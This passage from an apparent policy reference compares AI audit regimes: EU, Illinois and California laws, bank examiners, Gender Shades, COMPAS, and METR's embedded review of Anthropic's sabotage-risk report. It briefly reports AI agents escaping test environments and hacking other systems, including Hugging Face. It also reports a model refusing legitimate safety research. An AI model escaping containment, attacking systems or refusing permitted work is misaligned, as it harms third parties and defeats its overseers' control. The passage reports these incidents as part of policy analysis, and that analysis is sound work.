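- The power to stop or penalise. Somebody can block a release, suspend training or impose a fine.

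Suppose an auditor suspects that a model helps people make weapons, although its developer claims otherwise. A legal power to obtain evidence gets the auditor the logs that prove it, but the developer can then ignore the report. A power to demand a response forces the developer to give reasons for rejecting the finding, which a court or a journalist can later use against it. Keeping the model off the market requires a third power, to block its release.

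The auditor doesn't need to hold these powers itself. In Gujarat, the state regulator, not the private auditors, could close a factory, and the worst plants cut their pollution once the auditors' reports became honest. American accountants have a similar route to a regulator. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers fail to remedy must report it to the client's board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so, which means the client cannot keep the finding from a regulator that can impose fines.

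There are good reasons to keep auditing a model separate from deciding whether to halt its release. A nonprofit that did both would need a procedure for hearing the developer's side, someone to handle appeals, and money for lawsuits. Developers would also try much harder to influence it.

But dividing the work between an auditor and a regulator adds a step that can fail. New York City's department could fine employers under the hiring law, but it rarely looked for violations. A regulator helps an auditor only if it receives the whole finding and has staff who understand it.

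Developers do sometimes change their practices without legal pressure, as OpenAI did when it extended the monitoring of its AI agents after an outside test exposed gaps.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend posts and videos. It requires a yearly audit of every platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the Act, together with a European Commission regulation on audits, lays down the procedure:

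1. The platform hires an auditor at its own expense. The auditor must not have sold it related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and the fee must not depend on the result.
2. The platform gives the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answers its questions.
3. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each legal obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
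4. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable.
5. Within a month, the platform adopts a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead.
6. The platform sends the audit report to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes it within three months. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the regulators get the complete one.

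An auditor under the DSA therefore has the first power and, through its recommendations, the second. The Commission holds the third and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Several large platforms received negative opinions in the first round of reports, published in late 2024. These opinions are less damning than they sound because of the rule in step 3. Suppose a platform has 40 obligations and an independent 95% chance of meeting each. Its chance of meeting all 40 is only about 13%, so about seven in eight such platforms would get a negative opinion. The conclusions on individual obligations, such as the duty to reduce risks to children, are more informative than the overall verdict.

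A negative opinion doesn't lead to a fine by itself. The Commission imposed its first DSA fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened the investigation in December 2023, before anyone had published a DSA audit, so the audits did not start the case.

The main criticisms of the scheme concern the auditor's independence and mandate. The platform chooses and pays its auditor, which may want to be rehired the next year. The platform also influences the standard it is audited against. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks without specifying how much the risks must be reduced, and the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject those benchmarks, but it has to justify a stricter one to its client,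 whereas accepting them takes no effort. PwC's assessments of Facebook had the same weakness because they started from a list of controls that managers had written.

The DSA still improves on most AI audits because a platform that ignores a recommendation must explain why in writing and cannot withhold the full report from the regulator.

### European powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission all three powers over frontier models but doesn't require a yearly audit. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

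The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can then order the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so for refusing access alone.

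Under these powers, unlike in voluntary evaluations, the experts need no invitation and the developer cannot veto their report. But the Commission must first decide to investigate, and it usually does so because it already suspects a problem. A yearly audit may find problems that nobody suspected.

The law may also not fully cover tests of AI models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on sale but much weaker ones over the experiments that caused this year's incidents.

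The Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides for some external testing between investigations. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip external testing only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty.

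The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means that when evaluators are scarce, the developer only has to look for one, not have the model tested. The developer also appoints the evaluators, who test the model but don't judge whether the company keeps its promises.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In the United States, states have passed the main laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and a later one in Illinois as sharing a core template.

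All three laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so they exclude any model trained with fewer, however capable it is. They impose their heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

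Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. Both require a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the company writes this commitment itself. The commitment has some force, because a developer that promises outside tests and skips them has violated its framework. California can then seek up to $1 million, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws therefore give developers an incentive to promise little outside testing.

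People disagree about how well California can check what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more favourable. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, and it values the evidence this produces for later laws. But it also concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because California can investigate a company it suspects, but nobody is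 responsible for routinely checking whether companies follow their frameworks.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first American law that makes frontier developers undergo audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

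The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. The Act doesn't require rotation, a waiting period before auditors take jobs with the developer, or a limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one developer. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants may lack the technical knowledge and AI researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

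The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can restrict notes and copies, impose confidentiality, and insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews or model testing. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but it would have to argue this with the developer, which is its client.

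The mandate appears to be a check on procedural compliance. The auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and one that weakened its framework after a bad test result would only have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

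But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor auditing compliance with the whole section can therefore check whether the developer's public claims are true. If the developer states in a system card that a model gives no meaningful help with nerve agents, and internal tests suggest otherwise, the auditor has legal grounds to contradict it. Whether auditors read their job this broadly may depend on the first few contracts.

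The most serious weakness is that the Act entitles the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General only to a redacted version of the report, even if they ask for it. The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Under the DSA, by contrast, regulators get the complete text. The Attorney General might still obtain an unredacted copy in a lawsuit, but would first need to suspect that something important was missing, and the auditor's confidentiality agreement may prevent the auditor from hinting at it.

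The Act also leaves out the second power. The auditor makes recommendations, but the developer has no duty to adopt them or to explain why it won't.

The third power belongs to the Attorney General, who alone can sue under the Act. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about risk can face a civil penalty, with a ceiling of $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. An adverse audit carries no penalty itself, but it could provide the evidence for a lawsuit.

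A $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. The maximum fine for the same company under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion. If delaying a new model by a week costs $20 million, avoiding a $1 million fine wouldn't justify the delay, even if the fine were certain. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules may worry its customers and investors more than the fine does, which is another reason the redactions matter.

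### California's laws on auditors

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate people who audit AI systems but don't require any developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A recognised auditor may accept market rates from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result.

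AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules in full. Auditors may not check their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. They may not assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a material role in the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants instead follow their profession's rules and answer to its board.

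The auditor must list in its report the faults it found and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. This would help a reader judge a clean result, but the law guarantees the report only to the client. The auditor does not have to send it to the state, and the client does not have to publish it.

The legislature weakened both bills. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a larger change. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text covers audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. California thus shifted the audit from the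 AI system to the company's internal compliance procedures, much as British inspectors shifted from examining teaching to examining records of teaching. The final definition is probably easier to apply, and it lets groups that only test models work without registering.

The July version of SB 813 would also have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law gives an existing agency a smaller task.

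Virginia is at an earlier stage. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that its legislature has asked a commission to study whether the state should license AI auditors and to recommend legislation.

| Law | Who must have an audit | Who does it | Starting date | What can follow an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | A firm the platform hires | First reports in 2024, then yearly | A written response within a month; the Commission may fine up to 6% of turnover |
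| EU AI Act | Nobody routinely; the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model | The Commission or its experts | 2 August 2026 | Orders, restriction or recall, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | In force since 1 January 2026 | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | In force from 1 January 2027 | – |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A third party the developer hires | 1 January 2028, then yearly | A redacted report; the Attorney General may sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
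| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | A registered auditor, if a company wants one | Criteria by 1 January 2028, registration from 1 January 2029 | The client receives the report |

### State evaluators inside the companies

AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would go much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the bill would place state-assigned embedded evaluators in large frontier developers. These are outside examiners who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The bill defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so low revenue would not exempt a company.

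Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that these orders could include suspending a model's training, use or release.

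Bauer-Kahan argues for the bill on the grounds that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. The Illinois definition, which comes from the same template, shows how an incident like that could fall below the threshold. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face agents hacked another company without injuring anyone, so OpenAI could argue that the incident fits none of the four. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from developers' voluntary disclosures.

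A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between safety work, research and customers. An independent party would have to verify those figures. The Office of Emergency Services could limit how much computing power a developer uses for frontier research.

Neither bill is law, and Congress could block parts of both. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

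Some developers want rules of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation that would require frontier companies to carry out risk assessments, undergo outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic had already let evaluators in voluntarily, and the legislation would require its rivals to do the same.

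According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic could afford a compliance department that would strain a smaller competitor, and if its former staff wrote the tests, those tests might suit its models. A government that can block training could also favour companies with friends in office.

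On the other hand, a rule that makes a company wait before using its strongest model burdens the leading companies most, and Anthropic is one of them. The revenue and spending thresholds in the state laws and bills also exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. Sacks has a good case that Anthropic is capturing its regulator if developers choose the evaluators and write the standards, but a weaker one if the state assigns evaluators who can publish findings about Anthropic.

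### What bank examiners can and cannot do

Bank regulators have used embedded examiners for decades. Each of the largest American banks has its own government examiners, who work on it all year, some of them in its offices. The bank cannot choose them or turn them away. They can read any record and question any employee, and they issue formal findings that managers must address. If managers don't, the regulator can order changes, impose fines or remove the managers.

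Even so, the agency has to use its powers. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had detected serious weaknesses and told the bank's managers, but the examiners' superiors were slow to force a remedy.

Bank examiners' reports are also confidential, partly because a published warning could start a run on a healthy bank. Depositors therefore have to trust the regulator, much as AI users would if embedded evaluators reported only to a state office. The case for secrecy is weaker in AI because a warning about a model wouldn't cause a bank run, although details of a security gap would still need protection.

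Another risk is that examiners befriend the people they judge, since they work beside them for years. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have supervised. A state that embeds evaluators in AI companies would probably need a similar rule, but evaluators would find it harder to follow because an AI company can offer a technical expert many times a government salary.

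### Government without compulsion

The UK AI Security Institute has a government's resources but almost none of its authority. It tests models with developers' consent and has no legal power to demand a model, require an answer or delay a release. The US federal government has taken a similar approach for now. Latham & Watkins report that an executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

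The Institute's record is better than its legal position suggests. Taxpayers fund it, so no developer can threaten its budget, and companies value its expertise. Anthropic made its models refuse legitimate safety research less often after the Institute complained. A voluntary body can also start quickly and change its methods without waiting for a legislature.

A company that expects a bad result can send the model late, withhold the version without safeguards, or stop taking part. The Institute could announce that a company had withdrawn, but it might then lose access to the company's next model. It can therefore do most for developers that want its help, and the law has to deal with the others.

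As a compromise, an evaluator could first ask the developer for access informally, and a regulator could compel it only if the developer refused. Developers might then cooperate to avoid a formal order, and the evaluator would no longer need to please them to get access.

### Can a passed audit become a shield?

Once the law recognises audits, a developer may want one mainly to protect itself in court. Suppose a model helps somebody injure a bystander, who sues, and the developer presents a clean audit report in its defence. How much should the report count?

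An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, even if the claimant showed that the developer was careless. A later version instead created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could have rebutted with evidence. The final law has no certificates of this kind and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

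The amount of legal protection a developer gets from passing an audit affects audits as well as lawsuits. Suppose a developer expects $200 million in claims and has a 50% chance of losing, so its expected cost is $100 million. If a pass is a complete defence, it is worth $100 million, and the developer has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. If a pass only lowers the chance of losing to 45%, it is worth $10 million. Auditors would compete much harder to be lenient in the first case, especially where developers choose and pay them.

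Supporters of a stronger shield also have a reasonable argument. California doesn't require audits, so developers have little reason to hire an auditor who may find embarrassing evidence if passing brings them no benefit. The early bill would also have let the private bodies withdraw a certificate from a model that fell short, so their adverse findings would have had consequences. The legislature removed that power along with the shield.

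The final wording treats "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard as relevant but, oddly, does not mention what the audit found. Courts will presumably ask about the result, unless they come to treat the audit itself as a sign of compliance, as judges did with employers' policies in the discrimination cases Edelman studied.

A clean report has not always protected a company from legal action. Facebook reached a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission despite a favourable assessment from PwC. The Illinois law also leaves a developer's other legal duties intact, so a developer that passes the law's audit is not immune from injury claims.

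Illinois may have created a narrower legal protection through an exception to its ban on misleading statements about risk. The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer whose auditor had approved a claim could cite the report as evidence that it was reasonable to believe the claim. But a developer that kept repeating a claim after its own auditor had told it the claim was false would find it very hard to prove good faith.

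## Audits made without the developer's permission

In an uninvited audit, an outsider examines a developer's system without a contract, a legal mandate or the developer's permission, using only what a customer or member of the public can obtain. The developer pays nothing, does not set the question and cannot block the report. METR's reports on the DeepSeek and Qwen models are examples. Uninvited auditors usually have the most independence and the least access, so their record is a good test of what independence can achieve on its own.

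### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that classify faces in photographs as male or female, sold to software developers by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++). They suspected that existing sets of test photos hid errors, because about 80% of the people in one set and 86% in another had lighter skin. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. They ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017.

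The products got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in 21% to 35% of cases and that of lighter-skinned men in under 1%, although their overall error rates, between 6% and 12%, looked tolerable. Because the companies might have blamed poor photographs from African parliaments, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed people with both darker and lighter skin, and found the same pattern.

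Buolamwini and Gebru sent each company the *Gender Shades* results in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and published them the following February. The companies had time to respond but could not block publication. Raji and Buolamwini (2019, *Actionable Auditing*) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2018 |
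|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced theirs, so the audit probably hastened the changes. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police.

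The companies had good commercial reasons to act, because the study ranked three rivals on one scale and fixing the fault made the products more accurate overall. A finding that called for delaying a release or abandoning a product would have been much less welcome, and publicity alone might not have made the companies act on it.

Publicity also tends to make companies fix whatever the auditor measured. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing sex, the task auditors had publicly tested. It warns that companies may "overfit" their improvements to such tasks. A 2019 American government study tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for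 white ones.

The companies could still choose how to describe their progress. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the faces its software classified with at least 99% confidence. Outsiders could find the source of the difference because they could run the same product.

An uninvited auditor can still have ties to a developer it audits. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the study appeared, so by this reference's standard she would not be independent of one of the three developers. Her affiliation appears on the paper's first page, and anyone who doubted Microsoft's relatively good result could repeat the test.

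### COMPAS and the choice of standard

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now equivant), is a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, audited it in 2016 using data from a customer, the sheriff of Broward County, Florida. Under the state's open-records law, the sheriff handed over the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters matched the pretrial scores to criminal records and checked who faced a new charge within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

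| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. The company preferred predictive parity, which concerns the third row. By that measure, Black and white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate.

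Both sets of figures can be right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows how they are connected:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate. The first three rows of the table give, in order, the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and the positive predictive value (PPV). If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

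Suppose a score flags 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 100 people, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The score flags 50 people, including 30 of the reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't reoffend, or 40%. In the second group, 30 people reoffend. The score flags 30 people, including 18 of the reoffenders, so it wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who don't reoffend, or 17%. The groups fare equally by equivant's standard but very differently by ProPublica's.

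In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some conflict between measures of fairness was unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar general result: a score can meet three natural conditions of fairness at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

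ProPublica showed that COMPAS's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants, and equivant showed that judges had little reason to interpret the same rating differently depending on a defendant's race. These findings are compatible, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more when a score can keep a person in jail. A news organisation has no authority to make that decision for a court. The base rates are also open to argument because they count charges rather than offences. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the racial difference in those rates comes from policing.

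ProPublica's case was stronger when it used Northpointe's own measure of accuracy. Given two defendants, only one of whom reoffended, COMPAS ranked the reoffender as the higher risk about 64% to 66% of the time. Northpointe had written that 70% usually indicates satisfactory accuracy, and had reported 68% in its own study.

ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it did affect predictive values, the kind of figure equivant had preferred. Critics could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could not have done.

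### How developers stop uninvited audits

Facebook shut down two such projects in the summer of 2021. One was the Ad Observatory, which researchers at New York University ran to study political advertising. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's stated reasons for showing them. Facebook sent the researchers a formal letter in October 2020 and disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021.

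*Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) gave Facebook's reasons, which were that the extension broke the ban on automated data collection in its terms of service and gathered information about people who had never agreed to take part. Damon McCoy, one of the researchers, told Protocol that these people were advertisers who had consented to making their ads public, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Mozilla, the browser maker, had reviewed the extension's privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong", according to *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (Vincent, 2021). Flux (2021) quotes another of the researchers, Laura Edelson, as saying that Facebook acted hours after learning that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

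Clark also cited the privacy programme that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to run after the Cambridge Analytica affair. Within days, the FTC replied in a letter that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research". Samuel Levine, who wrote the letter, now runs the New York department that enforces the city's hiring law.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers shared their feeds, and the results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures showing people's bodies in particular ways. Facebook denied this. By AlgorithmWatch's account, Facebook called a meeting in May 2021, said the project broke its terms and European privacy law, and warned of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted other users'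 data on arrival, but it ended the project on 13 July because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Facebook denied to the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had threatened a lawsuit, which may be literally true, but a small nonprofit had reason to fear one.

Facebook's concern for privacy had some basis, since an academic had built the quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica affair. The company had also offered the NYU team a dataset on election advertising that it described as more comprehensive than the team's own. But a developer that supplies all the evidence can leave things out, even by accident. Just before Britain's 2019 election, almost half the British advertisements in Facebook's public archive disappeared.

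AI developers can also use their terms of service and account suspensions to stop outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited much of the testing that exposes dangerous behaviour, such as getting past a model's safeguards. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Suspended researchers can also lose the account they need for all their other work, so some choose milder tests or share their findings only with friends. These reports come from people who did the research anyway, so they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

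### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises from developers to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue them for breaking its terms, bypassing technical protections or accessing its computers without authorisation. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstatement if it did. In return, researchers would respect privacy, report what they find promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The confidentiality period delays publication for a limited time, whereas a developer with a right to approve publication could delay it indefinitely.

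The definition of good faith matters most. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which gave little reassurance to researchers planning to publish findings that would embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues want someone other than the company to judge good faith after the fact, based on what the researcher did.

Criminals could call themselves researchers to get these protections. This is a small problem for legal protection, because a criminal would fail the test in court. It is a bigger problem for protection against account suspension, because nobody can take back instructions for a nerve agent once a model has given them. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. That seems necessary for the most dangerous topics, but auditors would then need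 permission from the institution that vets them.

Developers have adopted only part of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft, but left the scope somewhat unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. Researchers had also asked for an exemption from American copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections. The Library of Congress refused it in October 2024 because it judged that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. A company's promise also cannot protect a researcher from criminal prosecution.

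### Data access under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to undergo yearly audits, also gives some researchers a right to data through two routes in Article 40. Under one, researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on it, such as public posts.

Researchers who want data that is not public apply to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its European base. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or how well platforms reduce them. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes,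 and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

The European Commission has enforced eligible researchers' right to collect public data themselves. It fined X in December 2025 partly because X's terms forbade this. Facebook had relied on a similar ban in 2021.

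Like the yearly audits, Article 40 applies only to the largest platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates. An AI developer could come under it by offering a chatbot that searches the web, for example, but the right would cover only risks from that service, not from a model the company had never released.

### What outsiders cannot see at a frontier developer

Uninvited auditors can do the most with a model whose weights anyone can download, because they can inspect and retrain it without needing an account that the developer could close. Even then, they cannot see the training records or the developer's own test results.

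If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders also cannot see its unreleased models or how staff use them. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose covers only released systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and testing the public product could not have shown how the agents organised the attack or whether anyone was watching them.

Uninvited audits can still make invited auditors more honest, because staying silent about a problem is riskier for a paid auditor when someone else may reveal it. Outsiders who retest the public product make exposure more likely without burdening the auditor or the developer. They cannot do this for claims about internal models, which only people inside the company can check.

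## METR's assessments inside Anthropic in 2026

METR can check some of what Anthropic says about its unreleased models. It published at least ten texts about the company between March and November 2026, and by October six of its staff had desks at Anthropic and access close to an employee's. Few outside examiners of AI have had as much access. But Anthropic could still redact what METR wrote, no law required the company to act on the findings, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

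### Reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

METR began by reviewing Anthropic's arguments about its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models then in use carried a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report in October 2025, with one review by its own staff and one by METR, as practice for duties its safety policy might later impose.

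For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. A reviewer who has both drafts can judge whether the redactions mislead the public. METR thought the exercise came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted than earlier work had, but it doubted that its methods would hold up against a developer that deliberately tried to manipulate them.

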